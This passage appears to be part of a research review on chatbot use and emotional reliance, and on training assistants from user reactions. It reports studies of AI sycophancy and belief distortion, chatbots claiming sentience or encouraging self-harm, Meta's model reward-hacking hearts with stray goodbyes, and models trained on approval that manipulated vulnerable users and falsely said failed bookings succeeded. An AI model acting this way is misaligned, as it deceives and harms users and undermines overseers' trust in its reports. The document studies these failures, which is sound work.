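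An automatic grader rated Claude as sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when the user pushed back and 9% otherwise. People pushed back most often about relationships, where Claude had heard only one side of the story. Someone who argues with the assistant until it agrees may look independent in the log but still leave with a worse view of their partner.

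In 22% of cases, people mentioned also turning to friends, family, professionals or other sources. The rest may have done so without mentioning it. Some told Claude they were using AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. Relying on Claude may be risky for these people, but it isn't replacing a therapist they would otherwise have seen.

### Heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied dependence more directly, through an analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use and a randomized trial. For the analysis, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, OpenAI built 25 classifiers. Five detect broad themes, such as loneliness or possible dependence on the model for emotional support. The other 20 detect specific signs, such as a user expressing affection or the assistant calling the user "honey", and run only if a related theme is present.

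The published totals for this analysis look inconsistent. The joint announcement, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), mentions nearly 40 million "interactions", while the paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, reports about 36 million classifications of over 3 million conversations. The "interactions" are therefore probably individual labels, about twelve per conversation. The abstract of an early version of the paper gives over 4 million conversations, but that version's main text and the later version's abstract both give over 3 million, so that figure is safer.

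OpenAI focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT aloud. It classed people as power users from the first day they were among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users, and compared them with a random sample of the mode's users. Every kind of emotional sign was more common in power users' conversations, and some were more than twice as common.

But most power users weren't emotionally involved either. Among about 6,000 who mainly spoke English, most triggered a typical classifier for signs of emotional involvement in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations. A random sample of ChatGPT conversations would include very few from these people, and they would barely affect an average over all users.

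OpenAI also followed power users for up to three months. For most, the signs became rarer or stayed about as common, but for a small group they became more frequent. The company couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had caused the increase or something else in these people's lives had, such as a bereavement or a divorce.

In November 2024, OpenAI also gave both groups a short survey and received 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from power users. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking to people face to face, though only a minority of either group agreed with these statements. About 400 respondents had enough English conversations to label. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend more often expressed affection, asked for support and described it as human. This is some evidence that the classifiers work as intended, which OpenAI otherwise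 checked against only a small set of examples. However, people chose whether to answer, and the survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, although voice mode had started on phones.

### The four-week trial

The trial could measure what happened outside the chat. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial in full. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study, and paid them $100 each. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

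The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three versions of ChatGPT with three kinds of task. The versions were text, a neutral and professional voice, and a warmer and more expressive voice. Some participants got a personal topic every day, such as what they were most grateful for. Others got an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, and the rest could talk about anything.

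Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use (compulsive use with bad consequences). The table shows how the final scores differed after adjusting for earlier scores, age, gender and time spent with the chatbot.

| Outcome (scale) | More daily use | Neutral voice, compared with text | Engaging voice, compared with text | Personal topics, compared with free choice |
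|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | +0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socializing (0–5) | −0.05 | No clear difference | +0.03 (uncertain) | No clear difference |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

The figures for daily use are probably per extra minute, the unit in the paper's graphs. If so, someone who used ChatGPT for five more minutes a day scored about half a point higher on dependence. The differences between conditions were much smaller, at most about a tenth of a point. The advantages of voice faded with longer use, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialized less and had more problematic use than heavy users of text.

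Longer daily use was correlated with dependence, but this doesn't establish that it makes people dependent. Participants chose how much to talk beyond the minimum, and those who socialized less at the start tended to talk slightly more. The starting scores for dependence and problematic use also came from the end of the first week, so anyone who became attached within days already had a high "initial" score. The result is much like a correlation from ordinary logs and surveys, although the repeated questionnaires make it better evidence.

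The comparisons between conditions are better evidence of cause and effect, but adjusting them for time spent undoes some of the benefit of random assignment. People with the engaging voice used the assistant for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text, so the adjustment compares voice users with text users who used it for unusually long for their group.

On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but socialized slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the change of season as other possible causes. A future trial could include such a group, or it could cap daily use for randomly chosen participants to test whether heavy use itself does harm.

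People who want an emotional conversation apparently choose voice. In an earlier comparison of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, most emotional signs were three to ten times as common in voice chats as in text chats. When researchers assigned people to voice or text in the trial, the difference disappeared, and signs in the assistant's own messages were most common in text. Logs alone could hardly have separated people's preference for voice from an effect of voice itself, because the users in them chose voice or text for themselves.

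### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

Harm can also start with a single piece of advice. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer website from December 12 to 19, 2025, for disempowerment, which they define by three kinds of distortion: false beliefs, value judgements that aren't the user's own, and actions against the user's values.

Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for distortion, because a transcript seldom shows what someone really values. They compare this potential to that of a doctor who controls the treatment and explains the illness. The doctor could mislead a patient, but most patients don't come to harm.

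A small Claude model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For beliefs, failing to correct a wrong statistic is mild, while confirming a delusion about a government plot is severe. For actions, the scale runs from a user asking whether to send a message now to a user handing over decisions in many parts of life. The model also rated four "amplifying factors" that may make distortions more likely. The rates below are per conversation and come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

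| What the model rated | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential to distort value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment to the AI | 1 in 150 | About 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | About 1 in 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
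| Treating the AI as an authority | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Severe attachment means someone's identity is tied to the AI ("I don't know who I am without you"), and severe reliance means they can't get through the day without it. Among people with moderate or severe attachment, using Claude in place of a therapist was most common, though many treated it as a romantic partner. About a quarter of those with moderate or severe reliance seemed to have no working support from other people.

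The ratings are less certain than they look in the table. Over 95% of them were within one level of a human's rating, but a program that rated every conversation "mild" would also be within one level of every human rating except "severe", so this is weak evidence that the severe ratings are right. The last row also looks odd because severe cases are more than twice as common as moderate ones. The classifier had trouble with this category and wrongly included users who made Claude call *them* "Master". The initial filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

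Distortion was most likely in conversations about personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. Claude mostly distorted beliefs by agreeing too readily, and seldom by inventing facts. Users usually asked for its verdicts and scripts, and few objected to them. Distortion of beliefs tended to grow during a conversation, as each confirmation led to a more elaborate claim. When the distortion involved values or actions, users more often returned for the same kind of judgement or instruction.

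The more severe an amplifying factor was, the more often the model found potential distortion. This seems plausible, but the same model rated both the factor and the distortion from the same transcript. A user's desperate tone, for example, may also have affected how the model rated Claude's replies.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred. In 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100), users had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them. Some cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600), users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. They found no signs of distorted value judgements. These rates are probably too low because people who regret something often don't tell the chatbot, although classifier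 errors could also have raised them.

To look at change over time, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that people had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Moderate and severe potential became more common, especially from about June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The increase also occurred within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain it.

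New models are one possible cause, since Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the sharpest rise. People may also have grown more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as Claude's ordinary mistakes became rarer, fewer people may have left ratings about them, making personal conversations a larger share of the sample. The data can't separate these explanations. Applying the same labels to random samples of conversations every month would at least keep changes in what people rate from affecting the results.

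In the same ratings, approval was above average for conversations with moderate or severe potential, but well below average for those with signs that someone had acted against their own values. The method partly explains this reversal, because expressions of regret were among the signs used to classify conversations, and people who regret an action are unlikely to praise the conversation that led to it.

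Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. Most showed no regret, so they probably didn't know anything had gone wrong. A developer who used such ratings as a reward could teach a model to encourage more false beliefs.

### Crisis and attachment among weekly users

OpenAI has published rates for users as well as messages. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the initial estimates below. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted the weekly rates into numbers of people, based on the more than 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

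| Possible sign | Weekly users | Messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI warns that signs this rare are hard to measure, that some of its flags are false alarms and that its estimates may change considerably. The groups also overlap, so adding up the last column would count some people twice. For suicide, the rate for users covers only explicit signs, while the rate for messages also includes implicit ones.

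The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused any of these problems. Some people in any population of 800 million are suicidal or psychotic, and a person in crisis may turn to a chatbot because it is available at night. People can't become attached to ChatGPT without using it, but OpenAI counts potential signs of attachment and doesn't report how many of the people who showed them had lost friends or neglected their work.

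OpenAI says that an update to GPT-5 reduced ChatGPT's unwanted responses in these areas by 65% to 80%. In difficult conversations about emotional reliance, clinicians found 42% fewer unwanted responses from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o. These figures measure how ChatGPT answers, so they don't show whether fewer people became attached. OpenAI has since added "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognize signs of harmful intent that build up over several conversations. This addresses a weakness, since someone may seem fine in any one chat while getting worse from week to week.

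An event that is rare in any one conversation can still affect many people. Sharma and colleagues suppose that a large chatbot has 100 million conversations a day. At their rate for severe potential to distort beliefs, the expected number of such conversations is:

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000 a day

At 76,000 a day, that is about 28 million conversations a year. They could come from the same 76,000 people having one every day, or from almost 28 million people having one each. A rate per conversation can't show which is closer to the truth. OpenAI's weekly rates are more useful because they count people, but they don't show how many of the people counted one week are counted again the next.

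### Chat logs and reports from people who say they were harmed

Rates from large samples reveal little about how a harmful relationship with a chatbot develops. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the chat histories of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some sent their logs directly, and others sent them through the Human Line Project, a support group, which removed identifying details. Journalists had already reported on several of the cases. One of the users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

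The logs contain 391,562 messages, or about 20,000 per person. The researchers read parts of them and drew up 28 labels, such as "the user expresses suicidal thoughts" or "the chatbot claims to be sentient". A Gemini model applied the labels to every message, with the three messages before it as context. On a sample of 560 messages, the model agreed with the researchers nearly as well as they agreed with one another (0.57 and 0.61, corrected for chance), but both levels of agreement are only moderate.

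Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. More than 80% of chatbot messages showed signs of sycophancy. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in about a third of cases. When users mentioned suicide, the chatbots usually acknowledged their feelings, but in a small number of cases they encouraged self-harm.

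These percentages describe 19 extreme cases and can't show how common such cases are, because Moore and colleagues excluded logs without signs of delusion. The study also has no comparison group. Chatbots may flatter ordinary users in most of their messages too, in which case the 80% would not help explain why these people became delusional. Applying the same labels to the long chat histories of people who report no harm would show which patterns are unusual.

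Conversations tended to go on much longer after a romantic or affectionate message, and such messages often appeared near claims that the chatbot was sentient. Moore and colleagues think such talk may keep people in the conversation, but accept that it may instead appear once people are already deeply involved. Either way, a safety test that stops after a few messages could miss the problem.

A larger study, *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), relies on what people remember. It analyzed 185 accounts submitted to the Human Line Project through an online form, 95 by the people affected and 90 by others, mostly relatives and partners. Clinicians judged that 102 of the accounts (55.1%) described delusions. The most common theme was a belief that the AI was conscious. In 50 of those 102 accounts, the chatbot had reportedly confirmed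 the person's beliefs.

In 56.8% of the accounts the person had become isolated, in 33.0% a relationship had broken down, and in 16.8% someone had lost a job. Four accounts described a death by suicide. The percentages are shares of people who came forward to report harm, and nobody verified the accounts. Morrin and colleagues therefore treat them as an early warning and make no claim about how common such harm is or whether chatbots caused it. The two studies aren't fully independent, because both recruited through the same support group.

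Isolation appears in about 31% of first-hand accounts but 84% of second-hand ones. Relatives may notice a withdrawal that the person doesn't, or they may write mostly about the worst cases. Their form also asked directly whether the person had isolated themselves. A chat log usually contains only the user's side, so even a complete log could leave out what the family saw.

In most of the 86 accounts that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that in April 2025 ChatGPT gained a memory of past chats and OpenAI admitted that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. The period also overlaps with the rise that Sharma and colleagues found in Claude's ratings. But the form opened in August 2025, and people are more likely to report recent events, so the dates would probably cluster this way even if neither ChatGPT change had done any harm.

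## What user behaviour should and should not teach a model

Suppose a user asks an assistant to say only yes or no to whether water is wet. It replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains about the extra words. A developer can use this exchange to train the next model in three ways. They can keep the question and get a good answer from somewhere else. They can train the model to imitate the logged answer, extra words included. Or they can treat the complaint as a negative reward, which makes that answer less likely. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, where they test both imitation and learning from complaints.

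### Keeping the question and replacing the answer

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) sampled 20,000 WildChat conversations, had GPT-4o-mini write new replies to the users' messages, and fine-tuned two small models on those replies. They then tested both on 500 difficult requests from WildBench, none of which are in WildChat. Vicuna-7B's score rose from 26.0 to 28.7 and Mistral-7B's from −19.0 to 56.2, though Mistral-7B had far more room to improve.

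These gains probably came mostly from GPT-4o-mini's new replies. The users supplied realistic questions, and their manners and motives did little harm because the models learned from the replies. In such a collection, insults and jailbreak attempts serve as examples of situations a model should handle well.

The main weakness is coverage, because the questions still come from WildChat's unusual users.

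### Copying the logged answers

Kleine Buening and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to reproduce the assistant's replies from a set of WildChat conversations in which users had reacted to them. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges which of two answers is better, fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. Its score for following precise instructions fell from 81.9% to 73.2%, and its score on a knowledge test from 58.1% to 51.2%.

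Some of the logged replies came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which does worse than Qwen3-4B on many of these tests, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. Training a model to imitate logged replies helps only when they are better than what it would have written itself. That was often true of WildChat's GPT-4 replies in 2023, but it becomes less true with every new model. The model also learns any flattery, needless refusals and errors in the old replies.

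### Learning from what users say next

*WildFeedback* turns complaints into training data. GPT-4 reads WildChat's 148,715 conversations with more than one exchange and looks for 18 signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, such as thanks, praise, a request for revision or a claim that the answer is wrong. About 13% of the conversations contain at least one. GPT-4 then summarizes what the user seems to want, for example "concise and direct answers", and writes a new reply following that summary and an instruction to keep the reply safe, because some users want harmful content.

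The new reply becomes the preferred answer, and the reply that drew the complaint becomes the rejected one. In another version, the model being trained writes both answers, one with the summary and one without. The result is 20,281 examples, each with a conversation, a preference and two answers. The model first learns to imitate the preferred answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then makes each preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

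For comparison, the researchers also trained each model on UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of prompts for which GPT-4 picks the better answer without user feedback. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval, adjusted for answer length.

| Model | Before training | WildFeedback, GPT-4's answers | UltraFeedback, GPT-4's answers | WildFeedback, model's own answers | UltraFeedback, model's own answers |
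|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 24.3% | 34.9% | 32.5% | 29.0% | 27.2% |
| LLaMA 3 | 22.9% | 34.2% | 32.2% | 30.1% | 28.8% |
| Qwen 2 | 28.7% | 39.4% | 40.6% | 42.6% | 38.3% |

The gains over the original models are large, but UltraFeedback produced most of them without any user reactions. WildFeedback did better in five of the six comparisons, by 1.3 to 4.3 points, but some of that advantage may come from its realistic questions rather than from users' complaints. GPT-4 models also wrote or selected many of the answers and judged the results.

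Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the outside teacher. Their method uses the fact that a model can often correct itself once it has read the user's complaint. It computes the probability of each word in the logged answer twice, once from the conversation so far and once with the user's next message added as a hint. The training signal for word *i* is:

*A*ᵢ = log [ *p*(word *i* | conversation, next message) ÷ *p*(word *i* | conversation) ]

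In the example about water, suppose that the model gives "YES" a probability of 0.80 without the complaint and 0.90 with it (all numbers here are invented). The signal is log(0.90 / 0.80) = +0.12, so training makes "YES" slightly more likely. If the complaint lowers the probability of continuing after "YES" from 0.60 to 0.05, the signal is log(0.05 / 0.60) = −2.48, and training strongly discourages the extra words. If the user changes the subject instead of complaining, the probabilities with and without the user's message are nearly equal, so training changes almost nothing.

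Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback's source data. Its win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its scores for following instructions, hard problems, creative writing and knowledge also rose slightly. When they trained it on 14,000 random WildChat conversations instead, the AlpacaEval gain was only 1.4 points and the score on hard problems fell a little. These improvements are smaller than WildFeedback's, but they are better evidence that users' reactions contain useful information, because no stronger model wrote new answers.

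The same method adapts to individuals. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences, the model's responses changed to match. Someone who wants a model to break its rules could exploit this, and Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a helpful correction from an attempt to corrupt the model.

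### Rewarding hearts at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its assistant on "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers first trained a reward model, a program that scores answers, to predict which replies would get a heart. They then trained versions of the assistant to score well on helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, varying the weight on predicted hearts between versions.

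| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from live users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts in the live test, so the increases are unlikely to be due to chance. But 28% more hearts means about 128 per 100,000 replies instead of 100, and nobody asked users who left no heart whether their answers had improved.

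The rise in "bye" is an example of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the developer wanted. People often leave a heart at the end of a friendly chat, so replies with "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The most heavily trained version began putting goodbyes in the middle of conversations, sometimes several in a row. The reward model also gave some justified refusals lower scores, because people rarely give refusals a heart. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety score to counteract this.

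Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the assistant a week later. But Denton and colleagues consider continued use an ambiguous sign of benefit. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where benefit and compulsion are hardest to tell apart.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

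OpenAI had already encountered problems with such a signal. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version on April 28. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's explanation of what happened.

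OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, follow the company's written guidelines, and are liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also suspected that the model's memory of past chats sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

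Tests before release mostly looked good. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and sided with the users, which it later called "the wrong call".

The episode is strong evidence that user approval can't be the final check on a model trained for approval, because the trial users' ratings were unlikely to expose a fault that made the model more likable. The episode is weaker evidence that the thumbs-up signal caused the fault, because OpenAI changed several things at once and calls its explanation an early assessment. The company has not published a comparison of the same update with and without the new signal.

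OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In its fuller account, it added that it would test for sycophancy before each release and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when users' ratings were good. These later promises are more convincing, because long-term satisfaction is ambiguous in the same way as continued use.

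### Models that learned to manipulate simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how badly training on approval can go wrong. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already received safety training, and had other models play users who rated its replies. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

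In one setting, simulated users told the model that they were tempted by drugs, violence or theft and rewarded it for supporting them. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage them. In another, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see the tool, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

Not all users would reward a model for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated that experiment with a group of users in which only 2% would. The model learned to recognize those users from descriptions of their character, even when the descriptions didn't call them gullible. It encouraged them to take drugs and gave everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model, because they contained none of the cues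 that set off the behaviour.

Fixes helped only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little, even when it made up three quarters of the data, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often worked better. But in the booking setting, the model switched from lying about bookings to talking users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

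These experiments show that such behaviour can develop, and that average ratings and general tests can miss it. They can't show how likely it is in a real product. The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harmful answers, and they call one of their settings unrealistic. Companies also combine users' ratings with other rewards, as Meta and OpenAI did. But the booking result doesn't depend on unusually gullible users, because real assistants also do work that their users can't check.

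Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, found the same weakness without any deception. Small models did tasks for simulated users by day and learned each night from the attempts that a separate model judged the users to be happy with. On customer-service tasks, the customers couldn't see whether the job was done. The judging model read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it approved were failures for which the customer had said thank you.

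On shopping tasks, where the users knew the result, an early version of the judging model counted polite thanks as success, and three of five models collapsed after the first night. A later version ignored any reaction without a clear verdict. Four of five models then performed close to what the best possible training would achieve for two weeks, but by day 60 they were no better than models that judged their own work, because they had too few lessons. Ignoring unclear reactions removes errors of interpretation, but it doesn't help when users lack the information to judge the result.

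### Noise and bias in real reactions

Users' reactions are hard to detect in real logs. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and found that most of these messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. GPT-4o-mini detected only 36% of this feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. *WildFeedback* adds that people are more likely to react when they are dissatisfied, so satisfied users are underrepresented in the feedback.

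Praise was less useful than complaints. The messages that led to praised answers were slightly more toxic than average, and in LMSYS-Chat-1M they were also of lower quality. Liu and colleagues read examples and found users praising the model for answering requests it should have refused. Rewarding a model for every praised answer would therefore reward some successful jailbreaks.

Training on users' complaints also gave mixed results. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the disliked answers using the users' feedback, then trained models on the rewrites. With WildChat data, this raised Vicuna-7B's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short tasks, from 6.09 to 6.86, a larger gain than from training on answers written from scratch. But the model's score on WildBench, which has longer requests, fell from 26.0 to 23.4, while training on answers written from scratch raised it. Liu and colleagues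 suggest that a model trained to guess what people left unsaid may follow detailed instructions less closely.

More data will mostly cancel out the errors of a classifier that misreads complaints at random, but bias needs a different remedy. If users consistently thank a model for work that failed or praise it for breaking its rules, training on more of their feedback will only reinforce the wrong behaviour.

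### Whether preferences are to blame for flattery

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) defend human feedback in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, pointing out that agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophantic. They examined three datasets in which people chose between answers, and had a model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was more agreeable 28.4% of the time and less agreeable 19.8% of the time, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. The gap was 10.6 points in an Anthropic dataset and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study differences in values.

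Much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims. But when users made invalid claims about morals or other people, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. Arena voters judged answers to their own questions, much as people do when they rate an assistant they are using. The study therefore weakens the idea that people always prefer flattery, but supports the worry about ratings from users in personal disputes.

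In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. Scores on a test of social flattery rose from 41–53% before the models had learned to act as assistants to 75–84% after they had imitated example answers. Training on preferences then changed little. Across three tests and three models, it raised sycophancy in four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. Replacing ratings with example answers therefore doesn't remove sycophancy if the examples flatter people.

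These results don't show that the thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o was harmless, because the three models are small and learned from different data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the findings by proving that training on preferences increases sycophancy when flattering answers are overrepresented among the model's highest-scoring answers. This depends on the model, the questions and the raters, so developers have to check each time.

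Telling a model not to flatter people isn't a reliable fix. *SWAY* (2026) reports that such an instruction made Llama agree with users more, while two Claude models overcorrected and disagreed more than they otherwise would have. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that a model trained to resist users may also ignore good evidence from them. A useful test therefore needs pairs of cases, one where the user is right to object and one where the user is wrong.

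Other proposals change the data or the reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative raters and balancing valid and invalid claims before training. Han and colleagues suggest counting predicted hearts only when an answer is also very helpful, which should stop a model from becoming less helpful in order to charm users. Neither group has tested its suggestion.

### What to train for

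If users' reactions can't set the standard for a good answer, developers need another source for it. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how the companies want their models to behave. Sharma and colleagues note that developers now often generate training examples from such documents, though human feedback is still central to training.

Writing a rule down doesn't ensure that a model follows it. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the failed update, but no test before the launch enforced it. Sharma and colleagues also examined a reward model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes preferred the answer more likely to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Logs can help by supplying realistic situations for testing whether a model follows its rules.

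The three views of chat logs mostly agree about vague, blunt requests. Released logs contain the wording of unclear requests and the corrections that followed, and provider analyses show that such requests are common enough to deserve attention. Critics of training on user approval have little to object to here, because people can usually tell whether an assistant understood them. The model should learn to make a sensible guess when little depends on it and to ask when a wrong guess would cause serious problems. It should also answer a bare command as well as a polite one. WildBench's results suggest that this training should exclude requests that are already precise.

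**Insults.** An insult is often a sign that something went wrong, but it rarely shows what. If a developer rewards a model for avoiding insults, the model may learn to soothe people or hide its failures. Apologies are linked to later hostility in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which suggests that soothing doesn't work well. A supporter of released logs would look for the mistake that preceded the insult and train the model to fix it. A provider could test which replies lead to a solved problem rather than a calmer message from the user. Someone who distrusts both signals would judge the reply directly, by whether it admits the error, continues the work and doesn't grovel.

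Logs of users pressing a model to break its rules are a useful source of test prompts, but it is dangerous to use those users' reactions as a reward. Users praise successful jailbreaks, rarely give hearts to refusals and sometimes leave after them, so rewarding praise, hearts or continued conversation pushes a model towards compliance. Providers can also use their logs to find harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses, provided that someone reviews the requests themselves. The model's answer should depend on the request and any real evidence about it, not on how often or how angrily the user repeats it. The claim "I work for OpenAI" shouldn't change the answer, but an explanation that reveals a harmless purpose sometimes should.

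**Fiction.** Approval is a better guide to taste than to truth or safety, and a reader who asks for a predictable romance is the best judge of whether it works. This makes Gupta and colleagues' case for released logs strong for fiction. A provider would add that a few prolific writers shouldn't decide what everyone's stories sound like. Learning one person's taste without changing the model for others would avoid much of this conflict. Critics would still want limits that don't depend on the reader's enjoyment, such as when someone uses role-play to extract dangerous instructions or seems to take it for reality. Companies also have to choose their own limits on sexual content, which can't be settled from logs.

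Views differ most on **emotional reliance**. Users tend to reward warmth with hearts and thumbs-up, even in conversations that could distort their beliefs. *Position* describes how support can turn into endorsement, as when an assistant comforts a frightened person by affirming the belief that frightens them. An assistant should take the feeling seriously without confirming an interpretation it can't check, and should leave room for other people in the user's life. Released logs can supply long conversations for testing this, and providers can see whether someone returns more and more often, but neither source can show whether the person is better off.

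### Frequency and severity

Frequency is a poor guide to which problems to fix first. By Shao and colleagues' figures, unclear requests contributed to friction in roughly 30% of Claude conversations, while Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort a user's beliefs in about 1 in 1,300. Ranking these problems by frequency alone would make unclear requests almost 400 times as important.

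Now suppose that an unclear request wastes one minute, and that 5% of the severe conversations lead to serious harm, such as a lost job or a broken marriage, which we value at 1,000 hours of someone's time. (The two rates come from the studies, but the other numbers are invented.) Then one million conversations would cost:

unclear requests: 300,000 × 1 minute = 5,000 hours

distorted beliefs: 1,000,000 ÷ 1,300 × 5% × 1,000 hours ≈ 38,000 hours

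The rare problem causes over seven times as much harm as the unclear requests. This result depends on the invented assumption that 5% of severe conversations lead to real harm. At 0.5%, the unclear requests would cause slightly more harm. A developer should therefore try to find out the real rate, which can't be learned by counting unclear requests more exactly.

The priority also depends on what training can achieve. If it could prevent half of the misunderstandings but only a tenth of the serious harm, it would save 2,500 hours on the first and about 3,800 on the second. That gap is much smaller than the gap in total hours lost, and a clumsy fix for the rare problem could cancel the benefit by making the assistant suspicious of thousands of people who are well.

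A reward averaged over conversations gives each rated conversation the same weight, so about 38 disasters in a million barely affect it. If the users were pleased with the answers at the time, those conversations even raise the average.

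## What users agreed to and what their logs expose

The people whose chats appear in these logs agreed to very different things. WildChat's users read a notice that Ai2 would publish their chats, while others only pressed a share button or signed up for a product.

| Record | What users accepted or did | What they can do if they change their minds |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Accepted two notices, one of them about publication | There were no accounts, so it is hard to show that a chat is theirs |
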